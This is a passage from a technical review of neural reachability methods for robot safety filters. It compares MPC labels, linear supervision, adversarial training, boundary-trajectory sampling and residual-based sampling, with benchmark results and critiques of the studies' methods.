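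The last phase runs for 10,000 steps at a lower learning rate and concentrates on states that the network classifies as safe but that have negative labels. For these states, the loss is the ordinary error multiplied by 100 times the predicted value. If the network predicts +0.1 and the label is −0.1, the loss is 2 instead of 0.2.

Good labels matter most in this phase. In the half-braking example, the label is −0.3 and the correct prediction is +0.2, so the modified loss would penalize the correct prediction twenty times more heavily than before. But by this stage the search can start from controls derived from the trained network, which makes such a label less likely.

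### Results on four systems

Feng, Qiu and Bansal compared the combined method with plain DeepReach, in the form Singh and colleagues had introduced, and with a network trained only on MPC labels. They tested all three on four systems, which later papers have adopted as benchmarks.

The vertical drone has a height, a vertical speed and a constant K that sets the strength of its motor. For 1.2 seconds, it must avoid the ground and a ceiling three metres up. The value function has only three inputs, so its true values can be computed on a grid.

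The quadrotor has 13 state variables: position, orientation (four numbers), velocity and rotation rates. It flies at up to 5 m/s in each direction and must avoid a vertical cylinder with a radius of half a metre.

The F1Tenth is a small radio-controlled racing car with seven state variables, including steering angle, yaw rate and sideslip. It must stay on a winding track while driving at up to 8 m/s, and its equations of motion change form at low speed.

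The fourth system has 40 variables. One of them, the publisher, influences the other 39, the subscribers, and the controller tries to bring them all into a target region. The goal here is to reach a set instead of avoiding one, but the same method applies.

| System | Plain DeepReach | MPC labels only | Labels and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 0% | 0% | 24.62% |
| 13-variable quadrotor | 71.26% | 42.99% | 93.69% |
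| 7-variable F1Tenth car | 0% | 0% | 76.08% |
| 40-variable publisher-subscriber | 38.21% | not reported | 97.14% |

The percentages are recovered safe-set volumes, measured after a statistical correction meant to keep unsafe states to at most one in a thousand within the set. For the first three systems, they are percentages of the whole state space, so 100% is not attainable. The vertical drone's true safe set fills 26.22% of its state space, and the combined method recovered about 94% of that set. On the quadrotor, 3.09% of states are collisions, so the upper limit is 96.91%. For the publisher-subscriber system, the figures are percentages of the true safe set.

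For the vertical drone, neither source of information was enough by itself. Plain DeepReach had a mean squared error of 7.81 and greatly overestimated the safe set, even though the system is simple. Training on about 10 million labels alone reduced the error to 0.41, but no safe volume remained after the correction. The combined method reached an error of 0.009 with about 10,000 labels.

Labels give the value only at isolated points, but a filter also needs the slope between them, because the slope determines the emergency action. Suppose the search finds full braking for the cart at 0.7 metres and 1 m/s, giving +0.2, but only half braking at the same place and 0.95 m/s, giving −0.2. If a network fits both labels, its value rises with speed, so the emergency action becomes accelerating toward the wall. The residual penalizes such a slope because it contradicts the dynamics. On the quadrotor,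 even 15 million labels were too sparse for the network to interpolate correctly without the residual.

Plain DeepReach failed differently on the car. Its value function stayed at ℓ, the present distance to the edge of the track, throughout training, so every car on the track counted as safe, whatever its speed. In the network form V = ℓ + (T − t) · O, an output of zero gives exactly this function, which may make it easy for training to get stuck there. Residual training does not always fail so badly. Singh and colleagues used the same form on other systems and recovered a substantial safe volume.

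All the methods trained for the same number of steps, but the combined method took 3 hours on the quadrotor and 5 on the car, compared with 1.6 and 2 for plain DeepReach. The extra time went mainly into balancing the two losses and computing the label loss.

In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Park and Tu (2026) reran the published code with three random initializations. Before any statistical correction, they measured intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the states a network classifies as safe and those from which its own controller stays safe. MPC-guided DeepReach scored 0.96 on the car, 0.99 on the quadrotor and 0.98 on the 40-variable system. A network trained only on the residual scored 0.70, 0.91 and 0.00 on the same systems.

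This supports the original ranking, although the residual-only network lacked DeepReach's sine activations and time curriculum. It also suggests that a network with zero recovered volume in the table can still be right about most of the car's states, because the correction raises the threshold for calling a state safe until almost no false-safe states remain.

Feng, Qiu and Bansal also tested whether the network did better than the MPC search that produced its labels. At speeds above 6 m/s, the learned controller kept the car on the track from 76.87% of states, compared with 69.38% for a controller that ran the search directly. The learned controller also took about 2 milliseconds per decision instead of 39.

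The learned value function then served as a filter for a driving policy trained by imitation. Without the filter, the policy crashed in all 30 test runs, after 36 metres on average. With it, the car completed 30 runs of 25 seconds without crashing and averaged 187 metres. Zero crashes in 30 runs is compatible with a true crash rate of almost 10%, and every run began in a state the method had classified as safe.

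### How much data the method needs

Feng, Qiu and Bansal varied the number of starting states. On the vertical drone, recovered volume levelled off at about 24% with roughly 160 starting states. The two larger systems behaved very differently from each other.

| Quadrotor: starting states | Recovered volume | Car: starting states | Recovered volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 89.8% | 150,000 | 0.0% |
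| 15,000 | 91.7% | 210,000 | 53.4% |
| 30,000 | 93.7% | 300,000 | 76.3% |
| 50,000 | 93.8% | 360,000 | 76.0% |
| 100,000 | 93.5% | 450,000 | 74.2% |

The quadrotor needed far less data than the car. With 5,000 starting states, which took 20 seconds to label, the method recovered almost 90% on the quadrotor. On the car, it recovered nothing with 150,000 starting states and 76% with 300,000. Labelling the 300,000 states took ten minutes of a five-hour training run.

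Feng, Qiu and Bansal conclude that data and computation grow mainly with the complexity of the problem rather than its dimension. The seven-variable car needed ten times as many starting states as the 13-variable quadrotor. The 40-variable system needed 80,000 starting states and about as much training time as the quadrotor. These results show that dimension alone is not enough to predict how much data a system needs.

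They are weaker evidence that dimension matters little, because the high-dimensional problems are simpler than their variable counts suggest. In the quadrotor model, height and vertical speed affect neither the horizontal motion nor the distance to an infinitely tall vertical cylinder, so the true value function does not depend on two of the 13 variables. It also stays the same when the whole scene is rotated around the cylinder. The 40-variable system breaks down into 39 copies of one two-variable problem, which makes it possible to compute its true solution.

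The car has no such shortcut. Its track lies in a 62.5 by 50 metre rectangle, so 300,000 starting states average 96 per square metre, and those 96 have to cover every combination of speed, heading, steering angle, yaw rate and sideslip.

A cleaner test would keep the problem the same and change only the number of variables. Park and Tu did this with the publisher-subscriber system, using from 2 to 500 variables, but they tested their own sampling method and a residual-only network, not MPC labels. Complexity also needs to be defined independently of how much data a system needs, because otherwise calling the car complex only restates that it needed more data.

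The order of training mattered more than the exact number of labels. When Feng, Qiu and Bansal trained on all times at once instead of widening the time window backward, the recovered volume fell to zero on both the quadrotor and the car. Even with labels, training evidently still has to get late times right before it moves to early ones.

The other stages had smaller effects. Leaving out either the initial training on labels or the final phase, which targets false-safe states, lowered the car's figure to about 66% and changed the quadrotor's by at most half a percentage point. Without refreshed labels, the vertical drone's recovered volume fell from 24.62% to 20.04% while its mean squared error rose 25-fold, so mean error is a poor guide to how much safe volume a network will yield.

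### Labels from a linear model

MPC labels are approximate solutions to the actual problem. Earlier, Sharpless, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Supervision for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional Neural Control and Differential Games*, replaced the dynamics with a linear approximation, solved that simpler problem almost exactly, and used the resulting value function to guide training on the real system.

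For linear systems under certain convexity conditions, the Hopf formula gives the value at a single state as the solution of an optimization problem with one unknown per state variable. It needs no grid and no information about neighbouring states. The calculation treats each possible end time separately and then takes the worst result.

The cart is a simple example because its dynamics are already linear. Full braking is the best control for every end time, and after τ seconds it leaves the cart at p + vτ + τ²/2. For an approaching cart, this position is smallest at τ = |v|, where it equals the exact value function, p − v²/2.

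For nonlinear systems, Sharpless and colleagues proved a bound on the difference between the linear value and the true value. The bound depends on how much the linear and true dynamics differ, and it shrinks to zero near the state around which the system was linearized. They then trained on the linear value in two ways.

The decayed scheme first fits the network to the linear value and its slope, then gradually shifts the weight to the residual of the true dynamics. These two targets conflict wherever the linear value is wrong. The augmented scheme avoids this conflict by giving the network an extra input λ, which blends the linear dynamics at λ = 0 into the true dynamics at λ = 1. The linear labels apply only at λ = 0, where they are correct, and the residual applies for every λ.

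In a 50-variable version of the publisher-subscriber game, Sharpless and colleagues found that the augmented scheme raised IoU to 2.4 times that of plain DeepReach and reduced the error by a factor of 23.7. The decayed scheme raised IoU to 2.2 times that of plain DeepReach and reduced the error by a factor of 3.5, but it trained almost 20 times faster because it needed no time curriculum.

On a ten-variable quadrotor, the decayed scheme raised recovered volume from 81.09% to 94.89% and cut training from 2.5 hours to half an hour. It also reduced the share of false-safe predictions from 1.86% to 0.73%. The augmented scheme recovered only 88.92% and took 4.5 hours. Sharpless and colleagues suspect that refining the linear solution was enough because this quadrotor's true solution is close to linear. They recommend the augmented scheme for strongly nonlinear problems.

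Most of the benefit seems to have come from starting with a simpler system rather than from the Hopf formula. In the 50-variable game, Sharpless and colleagues obtained equally accurate linear value functions in five minutes with the formula and in ten minutes without it. For the quadrotor, they learned the linear value function from the residual alone.

The decayed scheme worked without a time curriculum, whereas MPC-guided training collapsed when its curriculum was removed. This is possibly because the linear value supplies a label and a slope at every state and time from the first training step, while MPC labels cover only scattered points.

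A linear model can label an unrecoverable state recoverable, or the reverse, and a longer search will not correct the error. If the cart's brakes weakened at high speed, a linear model built around low speeds would miss the effect and label a fast cart recoverable when it could not stop. Feng, Qiu and Bansal argue for using MPC instead, partly because the linear method does not provide labels for the true dynamics. We cannot tell from the two quadrotor results which method is better, because the models differ in their dynamics and number of variables.

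### Labels against an adversary

The MPC search above assumes that only the controller affects the system. When wind or an opponent also affects it, a label has to reflect the best control against the worst disturbance, and searching over both together is much harder. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) searches over one side at a time and trains the network on two datasets. The first comes from optimizing the controls while the disturbance follows the current network's estimate of the worst action, and the second from optimizing the disturbance while the network supplies the controls. Because the network has to supply an opponent from the start, *MADR* has no initial phase of training on labels alone.

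In this setting, a poor network can produce optimistic labels even if the search is perfect. Suppose wind can change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction. At 0.7 metres and 1 m/s, the worst wind reduces full braking to 0.8 m/s², and the true value is +0.075. If the network's wind blows in the wrong direction, the wind helps the cart brake, and the label is +0.28. Labels in the second dataset tend to be too pessimistic, because the search there looks for the most damaging wind against controls that may be poor. Both errors shrink as the network improves.

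Teoh and colleagues tested MADR on a two-vehicle pursuit game that has six state variables, few enough to solve on a grid. In the grid solution, doomed states fill 7.51% of the measured region. The estimate was 7.82% with MADR, 4.60% with plain DeepReach, and 0.37% with ISAACS, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a controller and an adversary together.

The corresponding IoU scores were 0.997, 0.969 and 0.928, which makes the three methods look much closer than they are. Plain DeepReach missed at least 39% of the doomed volume, but this barely lowers its IoU because the safe set is so large.

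The difference between the methods was clearer in a test from 100 barely safe starting states. A pursuer using the grid solution caught the MADR evader in 17% of runs, the plain DeepReach evader in 71%, and an evader that also used the grid solution in 10%.

On a 13-variable quadrotor in simulated wind, MADR had a safe rate of 98.9% over 100,000 trajectories, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS. Teoh and colleagues also flew small drones with MADR, including in a pursuit game between two drones with 20 state variables in total. MADR still leaves some false-safe states. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) trace part of this problem to the residual loss, which penalizes errors equally whether they make a state look safer or less safe than it is.

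MADR and the original MPC-guided method both draw their starting states uniformly. Following the best trajectory from each state adds some variety, and a trajectory that begins near the safety boundary stays near it until its closest approach to failure. But the search cannot target starting states near the boundary. For the single cart, only about seven of 300 uniformly drawn states would lie within 0.05 metres of the braking curve. Better labels make those seven states more useful but do not add more of them. Feng, Qiu and Bansal leave where to sample to future work.

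## Computing trajectories that barely stay safe

A cart on the braking curve can avoid the wall only by braking fully until it stops. While it brakes, it stays on the curve, so the curve is a trajectory that ends with the cart at rest against the wall. Running the equations of motion backward from that end point produces boundary states without searching over control sequences.

Dallas and colleagues use this idea to choose training points for DeepReach. They find the end points and the controls with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that every optimal trajectory must meet. De Doná and Lévine had already derived closely related conditions for the boundary of the safe set in *On Barriers in State and Input Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2013), which Dallas and colleagues do not cite.

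### Why the trajectory arrives tangentially

The constraint surface is the set of states where the margin ℓ is zero, such as a cart touching the wall or a car at the edge of the track. A trajectory that barely stays safe touches this surface and then remains on the allowed side.

Suppose it touches the surface at time τ. The margin is zero at τ and is not negative just before or just after, so it has a minimum there. If the trajectory is smooth at that point, the slope of the margin at its minimum must be zero:

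∇ℓ · dx/dt = 0 at t = τ

The gradient ∇ℓ is perpendicular to the surface, so the state's rate of change has no component across it, and the trajectory arrives tangentially.

For the cart, ∇ℓ · dx/dt is the velocity v, so a barely safe cart reaches the wall at zero speed. A cart that arrives at 1 m/s is about a millimetre past the wall a millisecond later, and no finite braking force can keep it from crossing. De Doná and Lévine describe the same behaviour for a particle that a limited force pushes through space. The particle can't change direction instantly, so it can safely touch a wall only while moving along it.

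The argument fails if the system can change its velocity instantly. Dallas and colleagues give the example dx/dt = u, where the control sets the velocity directly. Such a system can reach the surface at full speed and reverse at that instant, so the margin has a sharp minimum where its slope is undefined. If the system can always reverse in time, every state that satisfies the constraint is recoverable, and the safety boundary is the constraint surface. Dallas and colleagues suggest that sampling uniformly around the surface might work well for a system like this, but they expect machines with complicated dynamics and limited control, such as racing cars, to need a more sophisticated method.

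### Costates and abnormal extremals

Tangency describes the end of the trajectory, but computing the trajectory backward also requires the control at every earlier moment. The maximum principle provides this through the costate, a vector q with one entry for each state variable. Each entry measures how much a small change in that variable now would change the final outcome. With two seconds left, moving the cart by 0.1 metres changes its final position by 0.1 metres, and changing its velocity by 0.1 m/s changes its final position by 0.2 metres, so the costate is (1, 2).

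Dallas and colleagues apply the principle to a minimum-time problem, which is to start from a state that satisfies the constraint and reach the constraint surface as quickly as possible. This may seem an odd choice, because the solution is the fastest way to fail. But the principle gives only necessary conditions, and trajectories other than the fastest one can also meet them. An extremal is any trajectory that meets them, together with its control and costate:

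dx/dt = f(x, u)

dq/dt = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀ q

u maximizes q · f(x, u) over the allowed controls

At the end of the trajectory, the state must be on the surface, the costate must be perpendicular to the surface, and the product q · f must equal 1 for a normal extremal or 0 for an abnormal one. The 1 comes from the elapsed time, which is the quantity being minimized. The elapsed time does not enter the conditions for an abnormal extremal.

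A cart half a metre from the wall and approaching it at 1 m/s has one normal and one abnormal extremal. The normal extremal is the fastest trajectory, in which the cart accelerates fully toward the wall and reaches it in 0.41 seconds, at 1.41 m/s. In the abnormal extremal, the cart brakes fully and comes to rest at the wall after one second. This trajectory satisfies the same conditions even though it takes more than twice as long.

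An extremal that barely stays safe is always abnormal. In a normal extremal, q · f equals 1 at the end, and since q is perpendicular to the surface, the state must be moving across the surface. A barely safe trajectory arrives tangentially, so its q · f is 0. Dallas and colleagues prove that the arrival must be tangential by placing a small ball just outside the surface, touching it at the arrival point. A trajectory that arrives at an angle from the allowed side enters the ball, whatever smooth control follows, and so violates the constraint.

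This gives three conditions at the end point:

ℓ(x) = 0

q = ∇ℓ(x)

q · f(x, u) = 0

The state is on the constraint surface, the costate q equals the gradient of the margin, and the velocity across the surface is zero. Setting q to the gradient rather than its negative selects controls that raise the margin.

De Doná and Lévine reach equivalent conditions without a minimum-time problem. They start from a state on the safety boundary and consider every direction in which the controls can move it. None of these directions leads into the interior of the safe set, because a state that could move into the interior would not be on the boundary. The best control can therefore only keep the state on the boundary. Since the costate is perpendicular to the boundary, the largest value of q · f that the controls can achieve is zero along the whole trajectory.

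*Barriers in Nonlinear Control Systems with Mixed Constraints* (2015) explains that a state that crosses the boundary outward is certain to violate the constraint later, and that no trajectory that respects the constraint can cross back in. This one-way property is called semipermeability, after an idea from the theory of pursuit games.

### The cart in reverse

The cart's margin is its position p, so ∇ℓ = (1, 0). The end conditions require p = 0 and v = 0, so the only end point is (0, 0).

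The costate equations are dq₁/dt = 0 and dq₂/dt = −q₁. At the end point q = (1, 0), so s seconds earlier it is (1, s). The control has to maximize q₁v + q₂u = v + su. For any s greater than zero, the best choice is u = +1, full braking. Running the cart backward from rest at the wall with this control gives

v = −s and p = s²/2

Eliminating s gives p = v²/2, which is the braking curve. The costate (1, s) equals (1, |v|), the gradient of the cart's value function. The backward trajectory therefore gives both the position of the boundary and the direction in which safety improves.

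In a system with n state variables, an end point must lie on the surface and have zero velocity across it. These two conditions usually leave an (n − 2)-dimensional family of end points. Tracing trajectories backward in time from them adds one dimension, giving n − 1, the dimension of the safety boundary. For the cart, there is one end point and one curve. For an eight-variable car, the end points form a six-dimensional family, and someone still has to choose which ones to use. The maximum principle replaces the search for the best controls, but covering a high-dimensional boundary can still take many trajectories.

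### From end points to training data

Dallas and colleagues begin with random states that satisfy the constraint and use gradient descent to move each one to a state that meets the three end conditions. They then integrate the state and costate backward together. At every step they use the control that maximizes q · f, which their software library, ChReach, computes from formulas that cover many common types of control limit. For example, if each control has its own upper and lower limit, the maximum is normally reached by setting every control to one of its limits.

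The test system is a car on an oval track with 20-metre straights and 12-metre-radius turns. The eight state variables are progress along the track, sideways distance from the centreline, heading relative to the track, speed, yaw rate, sideslip, steering angle and wheel torque. The controls are the rates at which the steering angle and torque change. The margin is 3 metres minus the distance from the centreline, so the track is 6 metres wide.

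The car's trajectories end at the edge of the track with the car heading parallel to it, while the other six variables are free. Tracing the trajectories backward from there leads to states well inside the track, such as one where a fast car must start steering immediately to make the next turn.

The steering angle and torque also have limits, which would normally add state constraints. Dallas and colleagues avoid these constraints by rewriting the dynamics so that a variable at its limit can only stay there or move back into the allowed range. They suggest smoothing the switch in the dynamics at the limit, because the maximum principle requires smooth dynamics.

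Shifting the sideways position of each boundary sample by a random amount of up to 10 centimetres produces states on both sides of the boundary. These samples make up 60% of the training set, and the other 40% come from the interior of the track.

The trajectories determine where the training evaluates the residual. They could also supply labels, since the value is zero on the safety boundary and the costate gives the value's slope there, but Dallas and colleagues do not describe using them that way.

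### The racing experiment

The baseline uses the same 60/40 split but draws the boundary samples uniformly along the track edges. For the cart, this would place 60% of the samples within 0.1 metres of the wall, at all velocities. At 1 m/s, the braking curve is half a metre from the wall, so the boundary samples at that speed would all be at least 0.4 metres from the curve.

Dallas and colleagues trained four networks with different random seeds for each setting. The networks had either two or three hidden layers of 512 units. After 30,000 epochs, or training steps, boundary trajectories reduced the failure rate from 0.66 to 0.30 for the two-layer networks, but only from 0.50 to 0.45 for the three-layer networks. Both differences were statistically significant. With longer training, the gap narrowed and the failure rate fell to as low as 0.08.

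In a separate test with 50,000 epochs, boundary trajectories gave significantly lower failure rates for every dataset size and both network depths.

The paper does not define the failure rate, which is presumably the share of simulated runs in which the car leaves the track. It also does not explain how the starting states for these runs were chosen. If each network was tested only from states it classified as safe, a more cautious network would have had easier starting states.

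Dallas and colleagues also varied the period over which the car had to stay safe, training three-layer networks for 70,000 epochs. Boundary trajectories reduced the failure rate from 0.35 to 0.16 at 4.5 seconds and from 0.47 to 0.36 at 6 seconds. They conclude that the method helps with long periods, where learning the boundary is harder. The improvement was smaller at 6 seconds, however, so these two results do not show that the benefit keeps growing as the period lengthens.

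To measure how well the networks reproduced the safe set, they calculated IoU against a reference network:

| Network | Setting | Boundary trajectories | Uniform track edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 30,000 epochs | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 layers | 50,000 epochs | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2 layers | 70,000 epochs | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 2 layers | 45,000 samples | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 2 layers | 60,000 samples | 0.73 | 0.51 |
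| 3 layers | 30,000 epochs | 0.60 (not significant) | 0.51 |
| 3 layers | 50,000 epochs | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 3 layers | 70,000 epochs | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 3 layers | 45,000 samples | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 3 layers | 60,000 samples | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Boundary trajectories scored higher in every row, and Dallas and colleagues report a significant difference in all but one. The exception, 0.60 versus 0.51, is puzzling. If the published spreads are standard deviations across the four seeds, that difference is about three times its standard error, while the difference between 0.75 and 0.72, which they mark as significant, is only about twice its own.

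The clearest benefit is faster learning. With boundary trajectories, the two-layer networks scored 0.70 after 30,000 epochs, while the baseline scored only 0.57 after 70,000. With three layers and 70,000 epochs, the baseline nearly caught up. Adding samples along the track edges did not help the baseline in the same way, as its three-layer score was 0.63 with 45,000 samples and 0.57 with 60,000.

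The reference for these scores is another DeepReach network, because an exact solution is infeasible to compute for eight variables. It was trained for 300,000 epochs on 110,000 samples. Dallas and colleagues describe it as having higher capacity than the networks they tested, but it has three hidden layers of 512 units, the same as their three-layer networks. Any error typical of DeepReach could appear in both the reference and the tested networks and go unnoticed. Scores with boundary trajectories level off at about 0.75, and without an exact solution it is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the reference. Dallas and colleagues do not say how they sampled the reference network's training data. If they used boundary trajectories, the comparison would favour their method.

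The baseline also differs from ordinary DeepReach, which draws its points uniformly from the whole state space. Here, 60% of the samples come from narrow strips along the track edges, but at high speed most of a car's safety boundary lies elsewhere. The experiment shows that those samples are better taken from boundary trajectories than from the track edges, but it doesn't show how much boundary trajectories improve on ordinary DeepReach.

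### The filter on a real car

Dallas and colleagues also tested the learned filter on a custom-built electric car with a motor at each wheel. A driver tried to race around an oval on a closed course while the filter adjusted the steering and torque. The filter used the control barrier value function with γ = 0.1. The researchers had trained the network with γ as an additional input, so they could adjust how early the filter intervened without retraining.

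The car stayed within the track edges. The filter changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees, and reduced the torque by more than 1,200 newton-metres before turns. The car slowed from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the start of a turn. A turn with a 12-metre radius requires about 1.5 g of sideways acceleration at 13.5 m/s, compared with 0.8 g at 9.7 m/s, so the filter had to act before the turn began. Each decision took about 3 milliseconds.

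In one turn, the driver steered too little and the filter corrected the car's path. In a simulation of the same turn with the driver's original commands, the car left the track. This is reasonable evidence that the filter prevented a failure, although the simulation used the same vehicle model used in training, and a driver without a filter might have reacted as the edge approached.

The road test shows that the filter runs fast enough on a real car and looks ahead. The test is not evidence for the sampling method, because Dallas and colleagues do not report a run with a filter trained on the baseline data.

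### Trajectories that miss the boundary

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so some of the trajectories they produce do not lie on the safety boundary. De Doná and Lévine work through an example with two variables, here called y and w:

dy/dt = 1 − w² and dw/dt = u, with u between −1 and 1

The system must keep y between −1 and 3. Near the upper limit, it has to stop y from rising, which it can do by bringing w to +1 or −1. This gives two end points on the upper limit, and the backward trajectories from them cross at w = 0, where y is about 2.33. At that crossing, bringing w to +1 or −1 works equally well, much as a car heading straight for a post can swerve left or right.

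Beyond the crossing, neither trajectory is on the boundary. The one that ends at w = −1 lasts three seconds, and only its final second is on the boundary. Earlier, at w = 0.5, it passes through y = 1.875, but the boundary for that w is at about y = 2.79. States on this part of the trajectory are well inside the safe set, because the system can easily escape by moving w toward +1 instead.

In *Sustainability Analysis of Interconnected Food Production Systems via Theory of Barriers*, Aschenbruck, Esterhuizen and colleagues (2020) applied the same procedure to a farm that raises insect larvae to feed fish. The larva and fish populations each have an upper and a lower limit, which gives four possible end points. They call the resulting curves candidate trajectories and caution that all or part of some curves may have to be ignored.

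The racing car example has false candidates too. Suppose the car is at the edge of the track, heading exactly parallel to the edge but turning outward. It meets all three end conditions, yet it was outside the track a moment earlier and is about to leave it again. Dallas and colleagues describe no step for removing such cases.

In residual training, false candidates mostly waste samples. The reachability equation holds throughout the state space, so a misplaced collocation point is still valid. They would do more damage if each came with a label of zero, because the network would then learn a boundary in the wrong place.

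The procedure can also miss parts of the boundary when the period is short. Suppose a cart is 1.5 metres from the wall, approaching at 2 m/s, and has to stay safe for only one second. Under full braking, it covers the 1.5 metres in that second and reaches the wall just as the period ends, still moving at 1 m/s. Its starting state is on the safety boundary for a one-second period, but the cart does not arrive tangentially, so no backward trajectory from (0, 0) passes through that state. DeepReach learns short periods first and has to rely on the other samples for them.

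De Doná and Lévine prove that, when the system must stay safe for an unlimited period, any boundary state away from the constraint surface lies on a trajectory that follows the boundary to the surface, though reaching it may take infinitely long. The candidates should therefore include every boundary state from which such a trajectory reaches the surface in finite time, provided that the end points cover every case.

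### Demands on the model and the constraint

Backward integration requires a formula for the dynamics, as DeepReach does. It also requires the derivatives of the dynamics with respect to each state variable, which appear in the costate equation. It therefore cannot be used directly in a simulator with unknown equations, such as the one in which Oh and colleagues trained their critic.

An inaccurate model shifts the whole trajectory, even if the end point is correct. In another example, De Doná and Lévine attach a mass to a spring and limit how far it may move. The trajectory ends at that limit with zero velocity. Replacing the spring with one that stiffens as it stretches doesn't move the end point, but it makes the safe set considerably smaller. DeepReach would learn the wrong boundary from an inaccurate model even without boundary sampling, and the sampling can't correct this error.

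Numerical errors may be a bigger problem. Motions that die out quickly in forward time grow just as quickly in reverse. If a small sideways slip of the tyres fades with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, an error in it grows by a factor of about 22,000 over one second of backward integration. The computed trajectory can leave the range of realistic states long before it reaches the start of a 4.5-second period.

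Park and Tu had a related problem with trajectories that run forward. In their tests on the F1Tenth car, the high-speed equations contain terms that depend on one over the speed and one over its square, which makes them very sensitive to the time step. The simulated trajectories often drifted far from the true ones, which put training points in the wrong places. Moving stray points back into the allowed range crowded them along its edges, and discarding them left mostly points from early in each trajectory. Park and Tu argue that MPC labels tolerate such errors better because that method uses the trajectories mainly to get approximate target values. The F1Tenth equations also change form at low speed, which the standard costate equation does not cover.

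The constraint has to be smooth where the trajectory touches it, as a straight track edge is. The corner of a box is not smooth because the gradient jumps there. De Doná and Lévine allow several smooth constraints at once, and their end condition uses the gradient of one that the trajectory touches. *Barriers in Nonlinear Control Systems with Mixed Constraints* extends the theory to constraints that involve both the state and the control, such as a braking limit that depends on speed, and uses a generalized gradient at the end points. Dallas and colleagues' version covers only a single smooth surface.

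Their version also assumes that no disturbance, such as wind or another vehicle, affects the system. If one does, the boundary trajectory must combine the best control with the worst disturbance, which changes the conditions for finding it.

### Comparison with MPC labels and later work

Dallas and colleagues object that MPC labels add computation, but they report no training times for either method. They also argue that MPC labeling uses data inefficiently because it does not target states near the safety boundary. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same system. They could work together, with boundary trajectories providing the starting states and MPC providing the labels.

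Two related papers appeared within five months, but neither cites or tests the method. In August 2026, Park and Tu compared their sampling scheme with MPC labels but did not include boundary trajectories.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a network backward through time without using the network's gradients, and draws training states from the whole state space. Somil Bansal, who worked on both DeepReach and the boundary-trajectory paper, is also a co-author of this one. One test uses a 13-variable quadrotor that has to fly through a gate while keeping its speed within limits. The new method's controller succeeded from only 4.8% of random starting states, mainly because gravity makes the quadrotor certain to break the vertical speed limit from most of the others. The method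 produced a safe region that covered 3.65% of the state space and passed the paper's statistical test, while MPC-guided DeepReach produced none that passed.

Because so few states are recoverable, better-placed samples could help a great deal. But the gate would be a difficult case for boundary trajectories because its constraint is not smooth. Feng, Sahin and colleagues list sampling the entire state space as a limitation that will become more serious in high-dimensional tasks involving physical contact, and they propose collecting training states from simulated runs instead.

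## Letting the half-trained network choose its next training points

Uniform sampling doesn't use what the network has already learned, but even a half-trained network can show where more points would help. Its residual shows where it violates the reachability equation, its gradient determines which control to apply, and the states where its value changes sign give an estimate of the safety boundary. Several methods use one of these to move the collocation points during training. They don't need a separate optimal control solution, but they depend on a network that is still partly wrong.

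### Sampling where the residual is large

The simplest rule puts more points where the network violates the equation most. It comes from research on physics-informed neural networks, the general name for networks trained on the residual of an equation. *Provably Accurate Adaptive Sampling for Collocation Points in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) traces it to a method that keeps adding points where the residual is largest. The residual-based adaptive distribution (RAD), which followed in 2023, instead redraws the points at random with probability

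p(x, t) ∝ ε(x, t)^k / mean(ε^k) + c

Here ε is the absolute value of the residual, and the mean is over uniformly drawn points. A larger k favors large residuals more strongly, and c gives every point some chance of being picked. In practice, the program draws a pool of candidates uniformly, computes their residuals, and samples the training batch from the pool with these probabilities.

Park and Tu tested RAD with k = c = 1, which spreads half of the probability uniformly. In the earlier example, where the residual is 1 on a thousandth of the points and zero elsewhere, each candidate in the bad region has a weight of 1,001 and every other candidate has a weight of 1. About half of the batch then comes from the bad region, compared with a thousandth under uniform sampling.

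RAD also changes what training minimizes. If the points follow ε^k and stay fixed during each step, reducing the squared residual at those points has the same effect as reducing the average of ε^(k+2) over uniform points. With k = 1, training therefore minimizes the average cubed residual, apart from the contribution of the uniform share of points. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) support using a higher power in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* They studied Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations, which come from optimal control and are closely related to the reachability equation. For a wide class of these equations, they proved that driving the average residual to zero guarantees an accurate solution only if the average uses a high enough power, and they concluded that the usual square is unsuitable. They recommend minimizing the largest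 residual instead, and RAD moves training partway toward that by giving large residuals more weight.

However, the residual can also be large far from the safety boundary. Suppose the cart's network is stuck at V = p, the present distance to the wall, much as plain DeepReach got stuck on the racing car. For an approaching cart, ∂V/∂t + H then equals v, so the absolute residual is |v| at every distance from the wall. On the rectangle of positions from 0 to 2 metres and velocities from −2 to 2 m/s, RAD would raise the share of points within 0.05 metres of the braking curve only from 2.4% to about 3.6%. Most of the points it moves would go to high-speed states outside that band.

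The boundary can also be wrong where the residual is zero, because an error at a late time spreads backward along trajectories that satisfy the equation exactly. RAD can still help by sampling the region where the error entered, but only if the candidate pool contains points there. A larger pool makes this more likely but requires more computation, and *RL-PINNs* (2025) argues that such methods scale poorly with dimension because they must evaluate so many candidates.

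A small residual does not always mean the network is accurate. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) trains networks for spacecraft docking, where the craft must reach a target without failing on the way. It reports that the training gradients almost vanish over most of the state space, which leaves the network poorly constrained far from the boundary.

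Givens and colleagues observe that a residual of one sign merely enlarges the learned unsafe set, which makes the filter overcautious. A residual of the opposite sign can cause the filter to label unsafe states as safe. RAD uses the residual's absolute value, so it places training points where either kind of error occurs.

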